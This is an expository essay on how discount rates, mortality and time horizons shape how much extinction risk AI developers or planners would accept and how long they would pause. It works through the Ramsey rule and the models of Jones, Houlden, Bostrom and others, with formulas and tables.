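# Discounting, impatience and personal time horizons as drivers of AI racing

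## Discount rates, time horizons and catastrophe risk

In AI racing, developers respond to their rivals by building artificial intelligence faster than they would choose to under a common rule. They are competing to build transformative AI, AI that can change the economy and human life at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The danger is catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss.

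Much of the economic and philosophical work on the subject treats it as a problem of timing. A developer can launch a powerful system now, at a higher risk of catastrophe, or spend some years on safety work and launch it later at a lower risk. Waiting also delays whatever good the system would do. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the developer to a heart patient who can have dangerous surgery today or wait for a more skilful surgeon while the disease continues. How long it makes sense to wait depends partly on how much the future counts, which a few terms describe.

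A discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which a decision-maker marks down future benefits and losses. With continuous compounding, a benefit or loss t years away has a weight of e^(-rt). At 3 per cent a year, a benefit ten years away counts for 74 per cent as much as the same benefit today, and one fifty years away counts for 22 per cent as much.

Pure time preference is the part of the discount rate that comes only from caring less about later times, not from risk or rising wealth. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Frank Ramsey (1928) took a rate of about three-quarters of one per cent as an example and worked out that an enjoyment today would then count about twice as much as the same enjoyment a century later.

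A time horizon is a cruder measure than a discount rate. It is the period beyond which outcomes carry little or no weight, such as a term of office. A minister who looks only four years ahead gives no weight to a benefit in year five, however large. A person's remaining lifetime is also a horizon, though people who care about their heirs give some weight to what happens after they die. Ramsey found that someone with a fixed number of years to live saves less than a community that goes on forever, and that the amount saved depends on how much the person wants to leave behind.

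A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe (or a death) happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a hazard of 1 per cent a month for a year. The cumulative risk is 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 - e^(-0.12), or about 11 per cent. The gap between cumulative risk and probability widens as the danger grows. A 75 per cent probability of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative risk of 1.39.

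### The Ramsey rule

Ramsey separated two things that public arguments about discounting often run together, the discounting of enjoyment and the discounting of money. Someone who can lend at 5 per cent must be equally pleased with £1 now and £1.05 in a year, whatever they think of next year's enjoyments. Economists connect the two rates with what they call the Ramsey rule:

discount rate = pure time preference + gamma × growth rate of consumption

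Gamma, or curvature, measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. An extra pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if gamma is 1, and a quarter as much if gamma is 2. When consumption grows at a rate g, the value of an extra pound is multiplied by e^(-gamma × g × t) over t years. Pure time preference multiplies it by a second exponential factor, so the total discount rate is the rate of pure time preference plus gamma × g.

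The best-known use of the rule is in the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change. Critics attacked it for using a discount rate of roughly zero, but Crooked Timber's *close to zero* (2006), a blog post, pointed out that the Review had not fixed a discount rate. It had set pure time preference at 0.1 per cent and gamma at 1, so the rate depended on consumption growth. If consumption grows at 2 per cent, the rate is 2.1 per cent; with gamma at 2, it would be 4.1 per cent.

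The growth term in the discount rate applies to small additions to the consumption of people who will be richer. It gives no reason to value a life in 2100 less than a life now, and extinction is not a small loss of consumption. Applying a market interest rate directly to human extinction is a mistake, or at least needs further argument.

A chance of dying acts like extra discounting. A person with a yearly mortality hazard m has a probability of e^(-mt) of being alive in t years. If a benefit is worth something to them only while they are alive, the hazard adds to their rate of pure time preference. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) give a life-table hazard of roughly 1 to 1.6 per cent a year at about age 65, so a 65-year-old with a pure time preference of 1 per cent should discount such benefits at roughly 2 to 2.6 per cent a year.

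The risk of dying does make people discount the future, but the effect is not huge. Tannira and Bettencourt report that mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than those researchers measure in people and animals. They suggest several other causes of impatience that could explain the gap, including need and uncertainty about the reward.

The Stern Review's time discount rate of 0.1 per cent a year was meant to represent the chance of human extinction from outside causes, though Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, considered the figure only vaguely justified. An annual chance of 0.1 per cent amounts to a 9.5 per cent chance of extinction within a century. A risk can be included in the discount rate this way only if the decision-maker cannot change it. The risk from launching an AI system depends on when the decision-maker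 launches it, so it needs its own term in the calculation.

### The dispute over pure time preference

Ramsey used a positive rate in some of his calculations but did not approve of it. He wrote that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". Most moral philosophers who have written on social choices agree. The philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen argued in 1992 that a date has no moral importance in itself. If later benefits are less certain, or go to richer people, a planner should account for the uncertainty or the wealth directly instead of discounting by date.

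One philosophical defence of a positive rate starts from partiality. People may give extra weight to their own children, so perhaps a generation may give extra weight to the generations nearest to it. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, suggests that philosophers reached their consensus against a positive rate by neglecting partiality. He also discusses Parfit's objection that partiality might excuse someone from benefiting distant people but gives no reason to discount grave harms to them. An AI catastrophe would be among the gravest harms, so the objection matters more for AI than for a project such as a railway.

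The climate economist William Nordhaus objected to the Stern Review's near-zero rate on other grounds. He denied that zero is the only ethically defensible rate. A generation might instead owe its successors at least as much capital as it inherited, which would allow many different rates. He also argued that pure time preference and gamma cannot be chosen independently if a model is to match the economy. If capital returns 5 per cent and consumption grows at 2 per cent, the Ramsey rule requires a pure time preference of 3 per cent when gamma is 1, 1 per cent when gamma is 2, and minus 1 per cent when gamma is 3.

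Nordhaus argues that the Review's assumptions lead to absurd conclusions. In his example, scientists find a wrinkle in the climate that will cost 0.01 percent of output every year from 2200 onwards. He calculated that under those assumptions it would be worth paying about $7 trillion, or 15 percent of world consumption, to remove it today.

The reductio has force, but market returns mostly show what people do with their own savings, which seems weak evidence about what they are entitled to do to others. Evidence of how people behave is still more useful for explaining a race, because developers' speed depends on the discount rates they actually apply. Ramsey's objection bears on whether that speed is justified.

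### When a delay pays

The simplest case is a payoff that arrives all at once. Suppose the entire benefit of an AI system comes on the day of a successful launch, and a catastrophe leaves nothing. A delay of D years then pays if

(1 - new risk) × e^(-rD) > (1 - old risk)

and the longest delay worth accepting is

D = (1/r) × ln[(1 - new risk) / (1 - old risk)]

| Fall in risk | Longest delay at r = 1% | at r = 3% | at r = 10% |
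|---|---|---|---|
| From 2% to 1% | 1.0 years | 4 months | 5 weeks |
| From 20% to 10% | 11.8 years | 3.9 years | 14 months |
| From 50% to 25% | 40.5 years | 13.5 years | 4.1 years |

Doubling the discount rate halves the delay. The rate r includes any hazard of dying before the payoff, so a chooser with 1 per cent pure time preference and a 1.5 per cent chance of death each year would accept a delay of 4.7 years in the middle row instead of 11.8. A fixed horizon is stricter, because a chooser who looks only four years ahead rejects any launch in year five, even a perfectly safe one.

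Safety usually improves gradually, so a developer has to keep deciding whether to wait longer. Tannira and Bettencourt derive a general rule for such problems: wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate, and act once its growth slows to that rate. Here the reward is the chance of success. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the chance of success initially grows by 2.5 per cent a year. A developer with a 3 per cent discount rate therefore launches immediately, while one with a 1 per cent rate waits about eight years, until the risk has fallen to 9 per cent.

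A developer might also have a 1 per cent rate but think that safety work removes only a twenty-fifth of the remaining risk each year. This developer launches at once too, because it expects the chance of success to grow by just 1 per cent a year. Tannira and Bettencourt stress that slow growth of the reward and a high discount rate produce the same behaviour. So nobody can infer a developer's impatience from a launch date without knowing what the developer believed about safety progress.

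People's measured discount rates also tend to fall with delay, so they are impatient about next month but fairly relaxed about the next decade. Suppose a developer gives a payoff t years away a weight of 1/(1 + 0.1t), and a two-year pause before launch would cut the risk of losing that payoff in a catastrophe from 20 to 10 per cent. Ten years before the launch date, the developer prefers to include the pause, but on the day it prefers to skip it, because launching immediately has an expected value of 0.80 and pausing only 0.75. Promises to slow down later, when it matters, are vulnerable to this kind of reversal, which happens without any new information.

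The rule leaves out what people already have and could lose in a catastrophe. Later sections therefore replace the single payoff with a stream of life-years or consumption.

### Three effects of impatience

Under the one-payoff rule, impatience can only cause haste, but with a stream of benefits and losses it has three effects, which do not all act in the same direction.

Impatience favours haste because it lowers the present value of any delayed benefit. A five-year delay reduces that value by 5 per cent at a discount rate of 1 per cent, and by 39 per cent at a rate of 10 per cent.

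Impatience also favours haste by making the loss from extinction count for less. If humanity's survival is worth one unit a year for ever, it is worth 1,000 units today at a discount rate of 0.1 per cent but only 33 at 3 per cent. Someone with the higher rate will therefore risk extinction more readily.

But impatience also shrinks distant benefits, including those that make the gamble attractive. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could raise people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. Undiscounted, that is 35 times as much life. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, and with a constant yearly chance of death in each case, the gain is from 18 discounted years to 33, which is less than double. This favours caution, because the later centuries lose nearly all their value while the next few decades, which a failed launch would take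 away, keep much of theirs.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, treat time preference as having two opposing effects, since it discounts both the risk of extinction and the benefits of AI-driven growth. Which effect is larger depends on whose interests count. The impersonal view includes people who will exist only if humanity survives, so extinction is a vast loss, and discounting removes most of the reason for caution. The person-affecting view counts only people who already exist or will exist whatever anyone chooses. They could lose decades of life or gain centuries, and discounting mostly removes the centuries, which weakens the case for haste. Even on this view, discounting can have the opposite effect. In Bostrom's timing model, it delays the best launch date if AI only lengthens life, but brings it forward if AI makes life very much better.

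### State risk and step risk

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularised a distinction between state risk and step risk. State risk accumulates for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. Asteroids are the standard example. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that, without a means of deflection, a collision is more likely by 2030 than by 2029. Step risk comes with each advance to a new level of technology. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the example of creating the first superintelligence, a single event around which the danger spikes.

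Delay can lower a step risk if people use the time well, but it lengthens exposure to every state risk. In the one-payoff rule, the yearly state risk is added to the discount rate, r. With a discount rate of 1 per cent and a background risk of 0.5 per cent a year, the longest delay worth accepting to cut the step risk from 20 to 10 per cent falls from 11.8 years to 7.9. The case for hurrying is stronger still if a successful launch would end the background risk, as superintelligence could, according to the 2022 analysis.

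AI itself can carry both state risk and step risk. In Gan's model, a system already in use is dangerous for every month it stays in use, and training a stronger one adds danger with each gain in capability. Slowing down spreads the same gains over more months, which by itself adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged. A later launch is safer only if safety research makes enough progress in the meantime, and nobody has measured how much a month of that research reduces the risk.

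### One chooser and several

All of this concerns a single decision-maker who bears all the risk and receives all the benefit. A company in a race does neither. It gains from arriving earlier but, as Gan (2026) puts it in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, bears only part of the hazard its speed adds.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would back a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," Hassabis answered. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and models companies that would stop if and only if their rivals stopped. It finds that rivalry can produce excessive risk-taking even among patient companies.

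If the delay rule is changed slightly to include a rival, a company can have reason to launch early even if it isn't impatient. Suppose a company has a discount rate of zero, and a pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 10 per cent. Without a rival, it would wait as long as the safety work took. But suppose pausing also lowers its chance of beating a rival from 50 to 40 per cent, and coming second is worth nothing. Its chance of both winning and surviving is then 40 per cent if it launches now and 36 per cent if it pauses, so it launches now.

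## How much extinction risk faster growth and longer lives could justify

The one-payoff rule ignores what people already have. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones puts existing lives and future gains into one calculation. He imagines a social planner, who chooses for everyone by adding up their welfare. The planner can run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, five times the usual American rate. While it runs, the AI also poses a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. The planner has to decide how long to run it.

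### The stopping rule

To keep things simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. The planner picks a run time of T years, humanity faces the whole risk immediately, and the survivors consume the new, higher amount for ever, with no further growth. If g is the growth rate, h the hazard rate and N the number of people, then

expected welfare = e^(-hT) × u(c) × N / rho, where c = c0 × e^(gT)

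The term e^(-hT) is the chance of survival. Consumption per person rises from c0 to c, and u(c) is the utility, or wellbeing, a person gets from a year of consuming c. Dividing a yearly amount by rho, the rate of pure time preference, gives the present value of receiving it forever.

The utility function is

u(c) = k + c^(1 - gamma) / (1 - gamma)

or k + ln(c) when gamma is 1, which economists call log utility. Jones gives death a utility of zero, so the constant k must be big enough to make living better than dying. He sets it from the value that Americans appear to put on their lives. A typical figure is $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or about $250,000 a year, which is roughly six times average consumption of $40,000.

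Call that ratio v(c), the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. It is worth leaving the AI on as long as

h × v(c) < g

Running the AI for another year exposes each person to a chance h of losing a life worth v(c), and gives them growth of g. The population and the discount rate multiply both the loss and the gain, so they cancel. The planner stops when v(c) has risen to g/h. Since v(c) starts at 6, nobody should switch the AI on unless its growth rate is more than six times its hazard rate, whatever gamma is.

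The value of a year of life rises with wealth, because richer people have more to lose and less use for extra money. Gamma determines how fast it rises. With growth of 10 per cent and a hazard of 1 per cent a year, the planner stops when v(c) reaches 10:

| Gamma | Run time | Consumption multiplied by | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 years | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 | 4% |
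| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 | 2% |

With log utility, v(c) is 6 plus the natural logarithm of the factor by which consumption has grown, so consumption must grow 55-fold before v(c) reaches 10. With gamma at 2, v(c) is 7c - 1 (counting today's consumption as 1), and it reaches 10 after a 57 per cent rise. If the hazard is 2 per cent instead of 1, g/h is only 5, which is below the starting value of v(c), so the planner never starts, even with log utility. Jones describes both hazard figures as "completely made up", so the table shows only how the answer changes with the assumptions.

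The extinction risk that faster growth and longer lives could justify depends largely on gamma. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), published by SIEPR, his research institute at Stanford, Jones points out that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person. Poorer people might too, because their consumption is lower. With a gamma of 2, someone with half of average American consumption would want the AI to run for about 11 years instead of 4.5, and would accept an 11 per cent chance of extinction.

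### Why infinite wealth is a weak reason to gamble

Jones's richer model spreads growth over time and makes the danger a single risk at launch. The planner either adopts the AI for good or never does, and adopts it if the risk is below a cut-off:

cut-off = 1 - (welfare without AI / welfare with AI)

When gamma is 2, a year's utility is 7 - 1/c, so a person with today's average consumption (c = 1) already gets 6 of the 7 units that any amount of money could provide. Jones discounts at 2 per cent a year, made up of 1 per cent for pure time preference less the birth rate and 1 per cent for the death rate. With ordinary growth of 2 per cent, welfare per person is 7/0.02 - 1/(0.02 + 0.02), or 325. Growth of 10 per cent raises it to 342, which gives a cut-off of 4.9 per cent. Infinite consumption from the first day raises it only to 350, which gives a cut-off of 7.1 per cent.

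With gamma at 1 or below, utility has no upper limit, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses gamma above 1.

The ceiling may not be fixed, though. In the talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell imagines a society whose only consumer good is horses. Its economists would conclude that consumption can raise utility only so far, which would be true of horses. But a middle-class American today seems better off than anyone in that society could be with any number of horses, so new kinds of goods must have raised the ceiling.

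Jones has since worked on this idea. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) estimate that the lifetime utility of Americans may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, whereas a calculation with a fixed utility function shows that it roughly doubled. The estimate is sensitive to the interest rate. If the correct rate is four percentage points above the Treasury bill rate, the same method shows that lifetime utility fell by more than half.

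If AI brought new products that raised the ceiling modestly, from 7 to 8.4, the cut-off for infinite consumption would rise from 7 to 23 per cent. The low cut-offs therefore depend on the assumption that AI only gives people more of what they already consume.

Other models of this kind give very different limits on acceptable extinction risk. With gamma at 1.5, a 3 per cent discount rate and AI growth of 30 per cent, Growiec and Prettner find that a planner should accept a one-off extinction risk only if it is below 0.28 per cent. Jones's formula gives a limit of about 15 per cent for the same values, so neither exact figure should be relied on.

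### Longer lives

An AI that could speed up growth this much might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones supposes that it halves the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The cut-offs become:

| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
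| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

In the SIEPR article, Jones calls it a surprise that halving mortality raises the acceptable extinction risk from about 4 per cent to "25 percent or even more".

Longer lives can justify more extinction risk than faster growth can, because a cure for cancer adds the same thing that extinction takes away, which is years of life. Extra consumption adds less and less utility as people get richer. Jones (2025) says in a set of lecture slides that each person dies either from cancer or from AI, and only the total risk matters. If the AI halved the death rate and did nothing for growth, the cut-off with gamma at 2 would still be 26 per cent.

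The acceptable extinction risk therefore depends heavily on how medicine would progress without the dangerous AI. Jones assumes that the death rate would stay at 1 per cent for ever without it. If ordinary research would instead achieve the same halving of the death rate 50 years later, the cut-off for acceptable risk, with gamma at 2 and 10 per cent growth, falls from 29 to 20 per cent. If ordinary research needs only 20 years, the cut-off falls to 12 per cent.

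Jones also questions how his planner values extinction. The planner treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, and a planner who agreed would choose lower cut-offs.

### A more patient planner

The discount rate cancels out of the stopping rule only because Jones made everything happen at once. It does matter in the richer model, and its effect depends on whether AI lengthens life. With gamma at 2 and AI growth of 10 per cent, changing the planner's patience gives these cut-offs:

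| Pure time preference less birth rate | Faster growth only | Faster growth, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.7% | 48% |
| 1% (Jones's planner) | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3% | 5.7% | 18% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 9% |

If AI brings only wealth, patience makes the planner somewhat more cautious, because extinction destroys a long future and wealth improves it only a little. This effect is small, and it reverses at high discount rates because a very impatient planner also gives little weight to future growth. Patience makes the planner much more willing to accept extinction risk if AI halves the death rate, because most of the extra years of life are far in the future.

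Jones also considers a planner whose pure time preference is 0.45 percentage points below the birth rate. With gamma at 2 and infinite consumption, the cut-off for acceptable extinction risk falls from 7 to 3 per cent if AI leaves mortality unchanged, but rises from 30 to 91 per cent if AI halves the death rate.

A 91 per cent chance of extinction in exchange for longer lives is hard to take seriously. The figure is so high largely because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever, and a patient planner counts all the extra people. He responds with a second example, in which the same number of people are born each year and the planner does not discount at all. Doubling lifespans then doubles the population, which would justify a risk of up to 50 per cent, lower but still enormous.

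Jones also separates the rate at which people discount their own later years from the rate at which a government discounts the welfare of later generations, as Tom Houlden (2024) explains in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*. In one of Jones's examples, people discount their own later years at 1 per cent a year, and an AI that doubles life expectancy to 200 years and makes consumption infinite justifies an extinction risk of up to 25 per cent.

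### Growth without AI

Houlden's extension of the model drops the assumption that growth stops when the AI is switched off. In one case, with gamma just above 1, AI growth of 10 per cent a year and an extinction risk of 1 per cent a year, Jones's rule gives an optimal time to run the AI of 37 years. If the economy can grow 2 per cent a year without AI, the optimal time falls to 15 years.

There are two reasons. Only the 8 points of growth above the ordinary rate now count in the AI's favour, and survival is worth more because life will keep improving anyway. With log utility the planner stops when

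6 + ln(c) + 2%/rho = (10% - 2%) / 1%

where c is again a multiple of today's consumption. The discount rate no longer cancels. At a pure time preference of 4 per cent, the planner runs the AI for 15 years and accepts a 14 per cent chance of extinction. At 2 per cent, the planner runs it for ten years, and at 1 per cent never switches it on. So Jones's best-known result, the one-in-three gamble with log utility, disappears for a fairly patient planner as soon as ordinary growth is possible. With gamma at 2, even a planner with a pure time preference of 4 per cent leaves the AI off.

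Houlden notes that these differences are much smaller if AI growth is 30 per cent a year, because people are already so rich when the AI stops that a further 2 per cent growth a year adds little.

Both versions assume that a world without the AI is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that existing technology may be dangerous, in which case growth can also lower risk. Both versions also assume that growth and danger arrive together. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks the danger could come sooner, because growth depends on machines doing nearly every task in a chain of production, while somebody could misuse an AI that is superhuman at only one task, such as hacking. That would make g/h low in the early years, when the planner is deciding whether to start.

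### Safer AI after a pause

Jones assumes a constant hazard, so his planner can choose how much AI to have but cannot make it safer. Houlden adds a six-month pause that cuts the yearly hazard from 1 per cent to either 0.95 or 0.9 per cent, with AI growth of 30 per cent afterwards. The pause raises welfare only when gamma is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut. At best, it raises the value of the future by 3.27 per cent. In the cases where it lowers welfare, the harm from delay outweighs the benefit of added safety, and the losses are around 0.4 per cent.

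Houlden then let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the hazard falling by 10 or 20 per cent for each year of waiting. At the slower rate, a 1 per cent hazard falls to 0.6 per cent after five years and 0.27 per cent after 13. In the original results, a pause was worthwhile in only a few cases, but in August 2025 Houlden reported a coding error and said that pausing was worthwhile in more cases once the code was corrected.

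A hand calculation supports this. With gamma at 2, pure time preference at 2 per cent and the slower rate of safety progress, launching at once raises welfare by 1.2 per cent compared with never having AI, while waiting 15 years before launching raises it by 2.2 per cent. Assuming a constant hazard can therefore make an early launch look much better than it is, even for a planner with quite ordinary preferences.

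Houlden acknowledges that any gain in safety from a pause has to come from research done during it. Gan models that research as a stock of knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later system. Gan's scenario uses judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of control over AI. The probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent at full speed. It can fall to 8 per cent if a laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows the same development path some months later. The laboratory's customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of service. The size of the reduction in risk depends on how productive safety research is, but assuming a fixed hazard excludes any such reduction.

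### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones later took up the other half of the problem. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will develop AI whatever the planner thinks, and asks what share of income, s, people should spend on making it less dangerous. The answer satisfies

s / (1 - s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1 per cent more on reducing it. A $10 million life is worth about 180 years of average consumption. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1 per cent, multiplying these three numbers gives 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8 per cent of GDP on reducing the risk. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 per cent.

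The full model gives larger numbers. In the baseline, people face a 1 per cent extinction risk at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which reduces the risk to 0.67 per cent. This calculation gives no weight to future generations. If people also cared about one future generation as large as the present one, the best policy would be to spend 29.5 per cent.

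Jones didn't know how much spending would reduce the risk, so he ran 10 million simulations over a wide range of values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

Actual spending on AI safety is close to zero per cent of GDP, according to Growiec and Prettner. Impatience is a poor explanation for spending so little, because in Jones's model some spending would still be worthwhile if the discount rate rose from his baseline of 1 per cent a year to 10 per cent, with his other numbers unchanged. In an interview with Dave Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said that the laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Each laboratory reasons that slowing down would not change what happens and that it may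 be safer than its competitors, and concludes, "So I should be part of the race."

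## How long to wait for safer AI while people go on dying

In Jones's basic model, the yearly danger is the same whenever the planner starts. If safety work can lower that danger, the planner also has to choose when to start. The simplest rule for choosing comes from a model Binder published in 2021, which Bostrom describes as a trade-off between background risk and the one-off risk of launching superintelligence.

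Binder counts only whether humanity ends up with a safe superintelligence. Until the launch, humanity faces a hazard rate h of extinction from other causes. The launch then either kills everyone or ends the danger for good. If the launch risk at time t is p,

chance of a good outcome = e^(-ht) × (1 - p)

Waiting raises this chance as long as 1 - p grows by more than h a year. It is the earlier rule about waiting while a reward grows faster than the discount rate, with the risk of extinction in place of impatience. If safety work lowers the launch risk at a steady rate s, the best moment to launch is when that risk has fallen to

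h / (h + s)

If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year and safety progress is 10 per cent a year, humanity should launch AI once the risk from launching it has fallen to 1 per cent. If the background risk is 1 per cent a year, humanity should launch when the AI risk reaches 9 per cent.

An individual is much more likely to die in a given year than a species is to go extinct. Someone with a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, who cares only about living to see a successful launch, would set h at 2.5 per cent and launch at a risk of 20 per cent. That is about twenty times the risk that would be best for humanity when the background risk is 0.1 per cent.

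Under this rule, better safety research can bring the launch forward without making it safer. Suppose a discovery halves the launch risk but leaves it above the level at which the chooser would launch. That level hasn't changed, so the chooser launches at the same risk as they would have without the discovery, but about seven years sooner.

### Now or never

About 170,000 people die every day. In a 2026 paper that takes the person-affecting view, Bostrom argues that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, and that going without it is therefore not a safe choice for anyone.

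His figure of 40 remaining years of life without superintelligence comes from a world life expectancy of about 73 and a median age a little over 30. The 1,400 years with it assume that everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 - risk) × 1,400 > 40

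so any risk of extinction below 97 per cent is worth taking. More generally, let m0 and m1 be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 the quality of life before and after. The cut-off is then

1 - (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

If life after the launch is also twice as good, the cut-off rises to 98.6 per cent. If superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, the cut-off is 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life after the launch is also twice as good.

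Discounting lowers the cut-off too. Discounting at a rate r has the same effect as adding r to both death rates. With no change in the quality of life, the cut-off is 44 per cent at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, and 32 per cent at 5 per cent. It stays at 97 per cent only if people care as much about a year of life in the 32nd century as about next year.

### How long to wait

The now-or-never comparison also assumes that the launch can never become safer. In Bostrom's timing model, safety work instead removes a fixed share of the remaining launch risk each year. Waiting longer makes the launch safer, but more people alive today die before it. His tables give the following best waiting times when a successful launch makes life longer but no better. The starting risk is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.

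| Yearly fall in risk | Discount rate | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| None | 3% | Launch now | Never | Never |
| 1% | 0% | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 1% | 3% | Launch now | 29 years | 76 years |
| 10% | 0% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 10% | 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
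| 50% | 0% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The wait is short when safety progress is fast, because the work is soon done. It can also be short when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves so little. The wait is longest when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but still fast enough to make waiting worthwhile.

If the risk from launching AI starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, and future years are not discounted, launching immediately gives the average person an expected 700 more years of life. Waiting 9.4 years raises that to about 910 years, even though about a fifth of the people now alive die in the meantime. On these assumptions, even someone who cares only about living as long as possible should wait most of a decade, which is a long time in an AI race.

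### The acceptable risk at launch

A formula for the risk at which to launch shows more clearly what the answer depends on. Suppose the launch risk has fallen to p, and let C = q1 / (m1 + r) be the present value of life after a successful launch.

Waiting a little longer has two benefits. The launch risk falls at a rate s × p, which is worth s × p × C, and people enjoy their present lives in the meantime, which is worth q0 a year. The cost is that some people die before the launch and the rest get its benefits later. A launch is worth (1 - p) × C, and waiting erodes that value at a rate m0 + r. The best time to launch is when the benefits of waiting equal the cost:

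s × p × C + q0 = (m0 + r) × (1 - p) × C

Solving for p gives the acceptable risk, p*:

p* = [m0 + r - (q0/q1) × (m1 + r)] / (s + m0 + r)

The chooser launches immediately if the starting risk is below p*, and otherwise waits until the risk falls to p*. The formula for p* agrees with the one in Bostrom's appendices, where he writes the threshold as B(C - A) / [C(B + s)]. Here B is m0 + r, and A is q0/B, the present value of life if nobody ever launches. Multiplying out and substituting for C gives the expression above.

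If s is zero, p* is the now-or-never cut-off, which is 97 per cent with no discounting and no change in the quality of life. Under the same assumptions, p* is 69 per cent if the risk falls by 1 per cent a year, 19 per cent if it falls by 10 per cent a year, and 3 per cent if it halves every year. The 97 per cent figure is so high mainly because it leaves out the option of launching later.

Even 19 per cent is probably too high, because the model overstates how many people will die soon. It uses a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which gives the correct average of 40 remaining years. But most people will die decades from now, and only about 62 million die each year (170,000 a day), or 0.8 per cent of the world's population. With a death rate of 0.8 per cent, the acceptable risk falls from 19 to about 7 per cent. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but a wait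 that starts from a 50 per cent risk would still last at least 15 years instead of nine.

### When impatience hastens the launch

The discount rate appears in both the top and the bottom of the formula, so it can push p* either way. Take m0 = 1/40, m1 = 1/1400 and s = 10 per cent a year. If the quality of life stays the same, raising the discount rate from 0 to 3 per cent lowers the acceptable risk:

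(0.025 - 0.0007) / 0.125 = 19%, but (0.055 - 0.0307) / 0.155 = 16%

An impatient person waits longer here, because the main reward is centuries away. If life after the launch is twice as good, the same change raises the acceptable risk:

(0.025 - 0.0004) / 0.125 = 20%, but (0.055 - 0.0154) / 0.155 = 26%

Now the reward begins on the day of the launch, and an impatient person resents every year of delay. The effect on waiting times is large. These are the best waits for a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year:

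| Discount rate | Life equally good after launch | Life twice as good after launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

The formula also shows exactly how much better life has to become for the effect to change sign. Impatience hastens the launch if

q1/q0 > 1 + (m0 - m1) / s

Life after the launch has to be only 24 per cent better if safety progress is 10 per cent a year, but about 3.4 times as good if progress is 1 per cent a year. Bostrom's tables support this. When the starting risk is 80 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent a year, and life becomes twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent lengthens the best wait from 22 to 31 years.

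Whether an impatient leader will rush depends on what that leader expects from AI. A higher discount rate should make leaders more careful if they see AI mainly as a way to avoid dying of old age, but more reckless if they expect a much better life within months of the launch and think safety research is going well. People promise both benefits when they talk publicly about AI.

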